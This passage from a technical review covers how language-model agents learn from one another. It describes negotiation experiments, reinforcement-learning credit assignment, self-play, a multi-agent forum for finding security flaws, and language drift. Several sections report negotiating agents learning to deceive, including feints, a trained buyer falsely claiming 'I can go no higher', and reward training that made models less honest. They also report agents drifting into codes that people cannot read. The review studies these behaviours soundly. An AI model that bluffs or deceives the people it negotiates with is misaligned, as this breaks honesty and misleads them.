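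That is plausible, but five models are too few to separate the effect of o3's opening offers from the effects of its other traits. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reports that first offers and final prices were strongly correlated when untrained models bargained with copies of themselves, at 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the argument, but showing that the opening offer causes the result would require comparing sellers that differ only in their first offer.

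A strong negotiator can also push a weak one into a loss. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1, acting as the seller, accepted a price below its own limit in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. Its average across opponents implies that it never did so with the other four models.

Agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of employees in San Francisco for a week, and Anthropic asked whether stronger models would have an advantage. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Stronger models clearly had an advantage in the Yale tournament, where buyers' shares ranged from 11.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash against o3 to 61.8% for o3 against DeepSeek-V3.

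### Do language models learn more than their partner's weaknesses?

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between two copies of a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning to train them against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. The tests added o3-mini, a partner that was not used in training.

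After imitation training, the models held out for better deals. The smaller model's share as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8% against GPT-4.1 and from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini, so the gain carried over to both partners. The larger model became too selective as a seller, and the proportion of worthwhile deals it closed with GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The larger model closed 99.0% of deals as a seller, and the smaller model's share as a buyer fell to 20.4% against GPT-4.1 and 11.6% against o3-mini.

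Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave no surplus points for walking away, even when that was right, and subtracted none for accepting a loss, so closing a deal could only help. This can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning lowered the part of the reward that measured surplus. After imitation, the smaller buyer closed about 70% of worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1, which works out to an average of 28% of the surplus. After reinforcement learning, it would have averaged 20.4% even if it had closed every one. The other parts of the reward, for well-formed commands and consistent offers, could total one and a half times as much as the surplus part and may have mattered more.

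A different reward produced a much tougher buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained against a seller that was a fixed copy of the original model. Software prevented the seller from selling below cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus if it made a deal, zero if it left, and negative if it exceeded its budget.

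During the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. From then until about round 20, it was so greedy that the seller kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers, and the number of deals recovered. After round 30 it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it kept the seller talking for longer and closed about 90% of deals. The agents of 2017 and 2018 got stuck in deadlock when they negotiated with people. This buyer got past it because its training partner was willing to leave, so the buyer lost deals by being stubborn while it could still learn from losing them.

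The trained buyer's average reward was 0.77 with new products and the familiar seller, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, which it had not met in training, it scored 0.41, while a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18. It kept much of its advantage over GPT-5.4, but its own reward nearly halved and its deal rate fell from 92% to 75%. Liu and colleagues credit "advanced persuasion". Some of the buyer's success may have come from persistence that worked on this seller, because its score dropped to 0.12 when they told the seller to be unyielding. That was still far better than GPT-5.4, which scored about zero. Nobody tested the buyer with people.

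Testing with different partners can also show that a gain is narrower than it looks. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers of contracts with seven to ten terms, using two fixed buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each seller then faced two new buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,152 negotiations. On a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's ideal contract, the largest model improved from 0.54 to 0.62, and the second smallest, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, gained slightly more.

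The smallest model, trained at ten times the standard learning rate, improved by 0.05 on average. But it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, while for other versions of the same model the gap was between 0.03 and 0.08. It had apparently learned something about the GPT buyer, but with only one buyer from each family, Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether the family or the individual model made the difference. The trained model also included fragments of computer code in 91.6% of its messages, and in negotiations that failed it kept making counter-offers without conceding anything.

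They also measured how much buyers lost when sellers gained. A contract has many terms, so a seller can gain by trading away terms that matter more to the buyer, as when A lets B have the balls, or by taking more for itself. At the standard learning rate, the two larger models mostly took more, and buyers lost about nine tenths of what sellers gained. At triple that rate, buyers lost about half of what sellers gained, so the two sides' combined result improved. The seller's reward was defined the same way in both cases and didn't include the buyer's result.

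### Learning to deceive

The kind of feigned interest that helped B appeared in the 2017 experiments. In one dialogue, an agent trained by Lewis and colleagues valued two hats at 5 points each and four books and a ball at nothing. It asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books and kept the hats. It scored 10 points and the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

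That is a strong reading of the example, because asking for nearly everything is also an ordinary greedy opening. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often such feints occurred or whether training made them more common. The agent also never said that it valued the books. It made a demand, which is not a claim about the world, so it broke neither FIPA's rule that an agent must believe what it informs others of nor a commitment to telling the truth. Rollouts can still lead to deception. People in the collected dialogues were mostly honest, so an agent that imitates them rarely produces a misleading message, but an agent that picks messages by their simulated score will send a misleading one if it scores best.

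Liao and colleagues found that self-play made their model more honest. The proportion of messages with false or inconsistent content fell from 27% to 6%. They checked for false statements about an item's value, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted an agreement. This check would not have caught a model asking for hats that had no value to it. Many of the early falsehoods were probably mistakes, and mistakes about the items make deals fail.

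The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained made false statements. With a budget of $56, it offered $30 and said "I can go no higher", and the seller accepted. The reward depended on the price and the budget and did not discourage bluffing.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies bargaining in which one side knows more than the other. Training a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to maximise its own gains made it more deceptive, although the reward never mentioned deception and a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. When only the buyer or only the seller was trained, that agent became a stronger but less honest negotiator. These results are better evidence than single dialogues because they compare honesty before and after training. They also suggest that keeping a negotiator close to a well-behaved starting model is not enough to keep it honest.

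### When both negotiators learn

Most of these experiments deliberately used a fixed partner. Bergemann and colleagues say that two agents learning together can settle into degenerate habits, and Tabacof and Joglekar say they did not test mutual adaptation. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents in both roles learned together and settled into a pattern that favoured one side and reduced the total value of the deals.

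*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being greedy but both do worse if both are greedy than if both cooperate. Language models that learned together by ordinary reinforcement learning consistently became greedy. Each model's training treated the other model as a fixed part of the environment, so it reinforced greedy moves for their immediate gain without accounting for how those moves also teach the partner to be greedy later.

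Opponent-shaping methods include that effect in the update. Agents trained with an early one, LOLA, learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a partner that cooperated and retaliating against one that didn't. The 2025 paper applies a newer method, Advantage Alignment, to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average choice would have. If the agent has been doing better than expected, the method reinforces actions that also benefit the partner, and if it has been doing worse, the method reinforces actions that harm the partner. An agent trained this way should return favours without being exploited.

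Agents that learn together do not always become greedy. The fruit agents came close to the best joint deal, and the copies of GPT-3.5 reached agreement in 96% of their games. In both tasks, agents got nothing if they failed to agree, and they valued the goods differently enough for both sides to do well. Liao and colleagues add that ten rounds of training may have been too few for the copies to develop habits that worked only with each other.

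## How language-model agents learn from one another

The language models learned to bargain because researchers updated their weights after each batch of conversations. Agents can also learn from one another through in-context adaptation, which leaves their weights unchanged. For example, an agent that searches code for security flaws can read another agent's post about a useful tool and start using it straight away.

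### Comparing conversations with each other

Many recent experiments that change model weights use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics problems. A reward is of little use in training without an expected reward to compare it with. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average reward of those attempts.

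Suppose an agent holds four conversations that begin with the same instructions, and the first and fourth succeed. The rewards $r_i$ are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each conversation's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the agent's words in the first and fourth conversations more likely and its words in the other two less likely, but limits how far any probability can move at once. If only one conversation had succeeded, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

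*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every token an agent writes in a conversation gets the same advantage. If the agent asks a pointless question and still succeeds, the update reinforces the question too. Correcting this takes a large number of conversations, because pointless questions also turn up in failures.

### What a partner's turns change

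GRPO normally excludes the partner's tokens from the update, but they still affect the reward. In the example, the partner may have volunteered a decisive fact in the first and fourth conversations but not in the others. The agent would then get +1 or −1 for exactly the same behavior.

The comparison also becomes less fair as the conversations go on. All four opening turns respond to the same instructions, but by the second turn the agent is responding to four different messages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, blame this for their poor results when applying plain GRPO to pairs of agents. For one pair, a coder and a tester both based on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, plain GRPO lowered the score on a set of programming problems from 17.6% to 10.3%.

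To fix this, they sample four candidate replies to the same history at every turn and compare those with each other. The conversation then continues from the best one. This raised the coding score slightly, to 18.1%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, a pair of agents solved 16% of the puzzles before training, 30% after plain GRPO and at least 96% after the new method. On a path-planning task, however, plain GRPO did just as well for the larger model, so unequal histories don't always spoil the training. The method also needs a score for every candidate reply, which is easier to provide for code and puzzles than for an open discussion.

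An agent can expect more reward in some roles than in others. The first player in tic-tac-toe wins more often than the second, so *SPIRAL* keeps a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth +1 has an advantage of +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. When the researchers removed the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a similar problem in teams of language models, where training was unstable when all the agents shared one reward mean and standard deviation, and most stable when each agent had its own.

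### Who earned the reward?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions by which agents produced a result. The restaurant agents stopped helping each other when each was rewarded only for its own part. With a fully shared reward, however, an agent that contributed nothing gets as much as one that did all the work.

One solution is to estimate how the team would have done without a given agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation when the agents write long texts. It also found that an agent's contribution can be negative. In some pairs where one agent proposed reasoning and another used it to solve a mathematics problem, the solver did better alone. A more thorough version uses Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over different possible teams. *From Reasoning to Agentic*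 (2026) describes another approach, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and judges what each agent contributed.

Zhao and colleagues combine a team reward with a local reward for each agent. The coder and tester both receive the team reward when the program passes a set of trusted tests. The coder's local reward depends on its own code. The tester's depends on whether a program known to be correct passes the tests it wrote, so it can't do well by writing tests that fail every program.

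Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, go further and reward individual messages. Their agents have to find the best of several options in a table of ratings, each −1, 0 or +1, and each agent sees only part of the table. A program calculates the probability that the correct option $y^*$ is best, given the information $K_i$ that agent $i$ has seen or heard. It then adds up how surprising the right answer would be to each agent:

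$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

The reward for a message is the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$. If a message raises the probability that each of two teammates assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2, each teammate's surprise falls by one bit, so the reward is two bits. Repeating a known fact brings no reward and a small penalty. The reward for a question is the reward that a truthful answer to it would receive.

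This could reward an agent for inventing a rating that happened to favour the right option. Chen and colleagues therefore reward only ratings that are true and that the agent has seen or been told, and they penalise invented ones. They don't penalise a true rating that temporarily misleads the team, which can happen when the best option's only bad rating is shared first.

They trained three small models this way, with one model playing every agent in a team, then tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. All three improved on all seven, including a set of hidden-profile tasks. Their combined scores were also higher than those of models trained on the same rating tables that learned only from the team's final result. The trained agents disclosed more of their private information. The method depends on a training task in which a program can calculate the value of every fact, but the test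 tasks didn't need this property.

### Playing against a copy

*SPIRAL* trains a language model by having it compete against itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Training on these games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science, from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the gain, with a score of 43.4%.

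Training against a fixed opponent worked less well than self-play. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests. The paper takes the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting its opponent's weaknesses. A model that was getting better in general would also win more, so the reasoning scores are more convincing evidence. The self-play model won about half its games against earlier copies of itself throughout training, so its win rate was a poor measure of how much it was learning.

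Poker may have helped with mathematics because the model carried over general habits of reasoning. GPT-4.1 examined the model's written reasoning and found that, late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results fit that explanation but don't prove that the habits caused the higher scores.

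Models that had already learned to reason gained much less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 60.4% to 61.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 23.9% to 25.9%. Ordinary training might therefore also have produced some of the base model's large improvement.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games and checked them by running independent versions against each other, which produced 29 families of games. Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model playing these games against itself, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so self-play accounted for only 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained. Imitating the same larger model on problems that weren't games gave 60.8%, so most of the benefit of imitation seems to have come from the larger model rather than the games. Variety still helped. Imitation on only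 the three original games gave 60.6%, and transfer to the reasoning tests grew with the number of families.

Learning from wins also reinforces tricks that are useful only in the game being played. *Stratagem* (2026) tries to correct this weakness by giving more weight to games in which the model's reasoning was abstract enough to apply elsewhere.

### Training models to work together

Cooperation adds a problem that competitive games don't have, because an agent may find it worthwhile to cooperate only if its partner does. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, illustrate this with a simple game. In each turn, an agent either works alone, for a reward of $R_{\text{ind}}$, or contributes a half-formed idea, for a smaller reward of $R_{\text{col}}$. Enough contributions lead to a breakthrough worth $R_{\text{syn}}$. If the partner contributes with probability $\pi$, then in a two-turn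 game the agent should contribute only if

$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \;\ge\; R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

The left-hand side is what the agent can expect to gain later, and the right-hand side is what it gives up now. With rewards of 1 for a breakthrough, 0.6 for working alone and 0.4 for contributing, contributing is worthwhile only if the partner contributes at least half the time. An agent that trains with a fixed partner that contributes less often correctly learns not to contribute. In longer versions of the game, agents tended to avoid collaborating even with fixed partners that collaborated 50% to 70% of the time, while two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more.

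Park and colleagues then trained small language models to discuss questions over three turns. A separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. An agent's reward for its answer at turn $t$ depends on the score $v_t$ of that answer and on the average score $\bar v_{t'}$ of everyone's answers in each later turn:

$$R_t = \frac{v_t + \sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}}$$

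Suppose one turn remains and $\gamma$ is 1. An answer that scores 0.3 but leads the group to an average of 0.9 receives 0.6, so an agent can be rewarded for a wrong answer that contains a useful idea.

Park and colleagues trained agents on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on school mathematics problems. Training changed how the agents used discussion but did not make them more accurate on their own. Phi-3, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, answered 60.9% of the problems correctly by itself before training and about the same afterwards. In groups of three, the untrained agents' accuracy fell from 67.7% in the first turn to 64.0% in the third, while the trained agents' accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. Nearly half of the final eight-point difference arose because discussion made the untrained agents less accurate and the trained agents avoided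 this decline.

Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether agents need to train together. Two small models had to find a path across a grid. One wrote and ran code, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. The pair solved 16% of the problems when each agent had trained alone and 96% when they had trained together. In joint training, the first agent learned to write proper search algorithms, and the second learned to correct its output. Swapping their roles after training reduced the score to 6%, so they had learned different jobs. Finding out whether they had also adapted to each other's habits would require pairing each of them with an agent from another training run.

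Separate models do better than one model playing both roles on some tasks and worse on others. In the same experiments, separate models did about three points better on coding, where writing code and testing it are quite different. On one mathematics test, a single small model scored 39.6% and separate ones 35.2%, perhaps because both roles involved similar reasoning and the single model could use examples from each role to get better at the other.

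### Learning from a majority

The experiments so far needed a program or a trained model to judge the answers. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) instead treat the group's majority answer as correct and train the agents on data they produce themselves. Three copies of a model each answer a question, and three other copies, the critics, revise the answers after reading a summary of what the others wrote. Each of the first three copies trains on its own answers that agreed with the majority. The critics train on discussions in which they ended up agreeing with the majority, including some in which they started with a different answer.

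The models learn by imitation rather than reinforcement, but they still learn from each other because the group decides which of their answers they imitate. On competition mathematics problems, Phi-3 scored 58.8% after one round of training and 66.0% after five. A single model trained on its own discussions stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since the single model's answers became more alike while the separate copies' answers did not. Copies of another model, Mistral, trained on the competition problems also beat several methods trained directly on school mathematics, although the test had only 100 questions.

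Park and colleagues had much less success with imitation. Training on the best 1,280 of their 12,800 discussions lowered accuracy by 11 points. Their results may have differed so much because the discussions came from untrained models and the training used neither separate roles nor a deliberate supply of corrections.

Learning from a majority is risky because the majority may be wrong. *Co-RL* (2026) also trains agents without correct answers, but it rewards each agent according to the predictions of the others. Its theoretical analysis shows that agents with different weaknesses can correct errors that a model rewarding itself would reinforce. However, the agents cannot correct a mistake they all share.

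### Arguing from opposed values

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model to settle disagreements that have no correct answer. In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent has to protect the client's confidentiality and the other has to seek justice for the prisoner. Both agents are Qwen3-14B, but only one learns. The other is a frozen copy that the researchers replace with the current version as training proceeds.

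The agents talk for up to seven rounds. If the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, detects that they have agreed on a plan, the learning agent summarises the plan and the judge scores the summary from 0 to 5. The score measures "Collective Agency", roughly how far the plan expands people's knowledge, well-being and ability to act. Conversations that end without agreement score zero. GRPO compares eight conversations about each dilemma. It updates the model on the discussion, not the summary, because the aim is to improve how the agents negotiate.

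During training, the share of discussions that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, then compared the models' solutions to new conflicts. It preferred the trained model's solutions to the original's in 63% of cases, and to those of a model trained for the same objective without negotiation in 73%. In the therapist's case, the trained model proposed persuading the client to confess voluntarily, while the original proposed an anonymous process that GPT-5.2 judged impractical.

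The skill carried over less well to open-ended questions without a conflict, where the negotiating model won only 40% of comparisons with the model trained without negotiation. It is also unclear how much the conversation itself helped, because the two models trained on different kinds of question. The negotiating model may have improved mainly because it trained on dilemmas. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a quick agreement may be a premature compromise. A single score for a whole discussion also can't show which argument led to the agreement.

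### Forty-five agents and a forum

The agents in Anthropic's software experiment had no training of this kind and had to learn from messages. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

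Copies of Claude Mythos Preview working this way found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent copies that searched assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The forum agents therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of their flaws were outside the core code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, Anthropic considers the number of tokens used per flaw comparable. By a rough calculation, the forum agents used about 200,000 tokens per flaw there and the independent agents about 310,000, but a sample of 21 flaws is too small to give this difference much weight.

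The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the forum agents mostly looked in different places from the other group. They could search wherever they expected to find the most flaws, and they built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Since all 45 started with the same weights and prompt, these specialities must have developed from what each agent did and read.

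The experiment doesn't show how much the forum contributed to this. Independent agents that were free to search anywhere might also have built tools and specialised, but Anthropic didn't include any for comparison. Anthropic also doesn't report how many flaws agents found by using methods that others had posted. Sharing was unusually easy in this task, because one agent's missed flaw didn't damage another's work.

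In a harder test, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together for 12 hours. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Those based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad. Specialising let agents work side by side without having to learn to work on the same files.

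An agent that learns from messages also has to decide whose messages to read. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested this with ten copies of a small Qwen model, each with different information. Agents guided only by prompts in choosing partners did worse than agents that chose at random. They settled on favourites without trying enough of the others, much as a Q-learning agent does if it never takes a random action. A method that increased exploration also helped GPT-5, so the weakness isn't confined to small models.

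### After the conversation ends

Training stores what an agent learns in the model's weights. An agent trained by Park and colleagues can therefore make better use of new discussions, even on new subjects, without keeping a record of past ones. It also keeps any bad habits it has picked up, and nobody can find these by reading the weights. Removing them usually requires retraining, which is slow. Anantaprayoon and colleagues needed about 110 hours on one graphics processor to train their negotiating agent.

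Anthropic's forum agents left behind posts, tools and a list of flaws, but the model itself did not change. A new copy of Mythos Preview would start where the first 45 did unless it had access to the forum, in which case it could use their tools immediately. A model from another company could also use the tools, even though it could not use Anthropic's weights. People can also read the posts and delete a bad one, although agents may already have copied it into their own notes.

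Developers can make what agents learn in a conversation last by training them on the transcript. Subramaniam and colleagues had critic agents correct their answers after reading what other agents had written, then trained the critics on those corrections. The critics kept what they had learned when the discussion was no longer in their context.

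## Language drift: when agents stop using words as people do

An agent that trains on its own conversations can come to write sentences that its partner understands but people don't. This is language drift, the loss of ordinary grammar or meaning when agents train for task reward. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) notes that it arises when designers combine learning language from examples with reinforcement learning.

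### Grammar, meaning and shared readings

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied drift with a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker writes a description, and the listener picks a scene. Both receive a reward of 1 if the choice is right and −1 otherwise. Most of the speakers had learned to write English captions before they played.

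In structural drift, the grammar goes. One speaker came to write "it is camping camping", repeating the last word over and over.

In semantic drift, words change their meaning. "The tent is in the tree" is a good English sentence, but the speaker that wrote it used "tree" to mean the ground.

In pragmatic drift, the speaker and listener agents interpret a sentence in a way that people don't. In one example, the listener had to choose between two pictures, and the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both. A person could only have guessed, but the listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to use the sentence for something narrower, such as a yellow hat, or even for darker pixels.

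One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift can occur on its own by making a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. It then varied how much of each agent could change in response to the reward.

| Parts that the reward could change | Success with the trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 92% | 90% |
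| Also how the listener processes images | 96% | 88% |

As the agents' performance together improved, people's performance declined. The changes are small, and reading the messages would not have revealed them, because every sentence was fluent and described the target. Detecting pragmatic drift requires testing the speaker with a listener that did not train with it.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lists another kind, functional drift, in which an agent's words stop matching its actions. For example, an agent may agree to one deal and then carry out another.

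### Codes invented from nothing

Drifting agents start with a human language, but agents can also start with meaningless symbols and invent a code. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes agents of this second kind. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a line style, each with four possible values. The other has to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape. It asks two one-symbol questions and gets a one-symbol answer to each. Both agents receive the same reward, which depends on whether the second agent's final guess is right.

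Kottur and colleagues trained pairs of agents on 80% of the 64 possible objects and tested them on the rest. Every kind of pair reached perfect accuracy on the training objects, but the codes they developed differed a lot.

With 64 symbols for each agent, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object a two-symbol name. Symbols 14 and 31 together meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 and 1. Such names don't help describe an object that has no name yet, and the two agents got both properties right in only 25.6% of new cases.

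Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one symbol per property and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way. The questioner conveyed both properties with its first symbol, and the answerer's two replies had meaning only in combination. The agents' success rate on new objects was 38.5%.

In the last version, the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the previous round. Since it could not tell the first question from the second, a symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The agents now used one question symbol for shape, another for colour and a third for style, and one particular answer to the colour question always meant blue. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%.

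These restrictions made the code regular, but a person would still need a dictionary to read it. In the picture game, too, a speaker that began without any English succeeded 98% of the time with its own listener but 50% of the time with people, the same as guessing. Badly drifted English can be just as hard to read, but a drifting agent has an original model, and designers can train it to stay close to that model.

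### What happened at Facebook

Lewis and colleagues at Facebook kept one of their negotiating agents fixed because both drifted away from human language when they learned together. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces a conversation that Facebook gave to The Atlantic. One agent writes "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of full stops, and the other replies "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". A Facebook spokesperson said such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal.

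The fact-checking site Snopes quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as saying that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". Batra compared the result to repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. This was only an illustration, and it doesn't fit the transcript well, because the games in the published experiments had at most seven items, so eight repetitions of "to me" are unlikely to be a count of balls. Some of the repetition may have meant nothing. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a similar experiment with translation, in which an agent kept sending the same word because it had no incentive to end its message.

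At the end of July 2017, news outlets reported that Facebook had rushed to shut its agents down because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the coverage, including an Australian broadcaster's talk of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The researchers had stopped some experiments and changed the training because they wanted agents that could talk to people. Facebook had already described the drift and the solution in its June announcement.

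### Why the reward allows it

Suppose a speaker observes a situation $o$ and sends the message $s(o)$, and the listener responds with the action $r(s(o))$. The reward depends only on the situation and the action. Now let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps messages one for one, such as writing "punk" wherever the speaker would have written "child" and the reverse. If the speaker applies the rule and the listener undoes it, then

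$$r\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s(o)))\bigr)=r(s(o))$$

If the speaker and listener both swap the meanings of their messages in the same way, the listener still takes the same action in each situation as before, so the reward doesn't change. Task reward alone therefore can't favour English over any code made by swapping its messages around.

This explains why agents are free to drift from English. They do so because training reinforces any change that helps the current listener, even slightly. Lee and colleagues found that reward training made common words rarer, possibly because these words do little to distinguish one message from another. For instance, an agent trained only for reward produced "to" in 22% of the places where the correct English contained it. A listener that is also learning soon adjusts to the missing words, so omitting them lowers the reward less and less. A fixed listener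 keeps interpreting words the same way, so odd usage usually lowers the reward unless it exploits a quirk of that listener.

### Practising English and penalising change

The simplest remedy is to keep training on human examples while the agents learn from reward. Designers add the two losses, or errors to minimise, and choose a weight $\alpha$ for the human examples:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{supervised}}$$

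This preserves whatever the examples contain, and a larger weight preserves more of it. But the examples are often about something else, so they may show good grammar without showing how to tell two similar pictures apart.

Another remedy penalises the agent for leaving its original model, $\pi_0$. In a common form, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,m)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi_0(m\mid x)}\right]$$

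where $x$ is what the agent observes, $m$ is its message and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training raises the probability of a message from 1% to 10%, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta=0.1$ the message loses 0.23 of its reward. The average of the logarithm over the agent's messages is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

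Lazaridou and colleagues tried both remedies. They also tried a "reranker", in which a frozen captioning model drafts 20 captions and the reward trains only a separate component that chooses between them. The results are for pairs of similar pictures.

| Speaker | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training, no penalty | 82% | 62% |
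| Reward training, KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reward and captions together, α = 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Reward and captions together, α = 1 | 90% | 69% |
| Best reranker | 83% | 86% |

The penalty almost completely prevented the loss of grammar. It also helped people understand the messages, but people still did worse with them than with messages from the captioning model that had never trained for reward. Adding captions to the training had the same weakness. Both methods constrain the speaker's words but let the listener give them new meanings, so they offer little protection against pragmatic drift.

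Replacing the learning listener with a fixed one, trained in advance on human captions, raised people's success with the penalised speaker from 69% to 75%. But their success with the speaker trained on both reward and captions, with the lower weight, fell from 71% to 68%.

The reranker did best because the reward couldn't alter the sentences. He and colleagues had protected their bargaining agents similarly, by letting reward change the choice of dialogue act but not the wording. But a reranker can only choose among sentences the frozen model generates. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general language model, whose drafts may not suit the situation at all. The speaker that put the tent in the tree was also a reranker, so freezing the captioning model did not rule out semantic drift.

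### Fluent sentences about the wrong thing

Lee and colleagues chained two translation agents, which makes drift easy to measure. The first agent translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. Both agents first learned from translated talks, then trained together on image captions. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so the reward did not require the English to be correct.

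To keep the messages English, the researchers added two terms:

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{image}\mid m)$$

Here $m$ is the English message and $p_B$ is the German agent's probability. The middle term comes from a language model and rewards messages that look like ordinary English. The last term, visual grounding, rewards messages that help a separate program pick out the image the caption describes.

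A language model alone can reward fluent sentences that don't convey the intended message. Lee and colleagues point out that "democracy is a political system" is good English even when the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". Grounding rules out such a sentence because it wouldn't help anyone find a picture of elephants.

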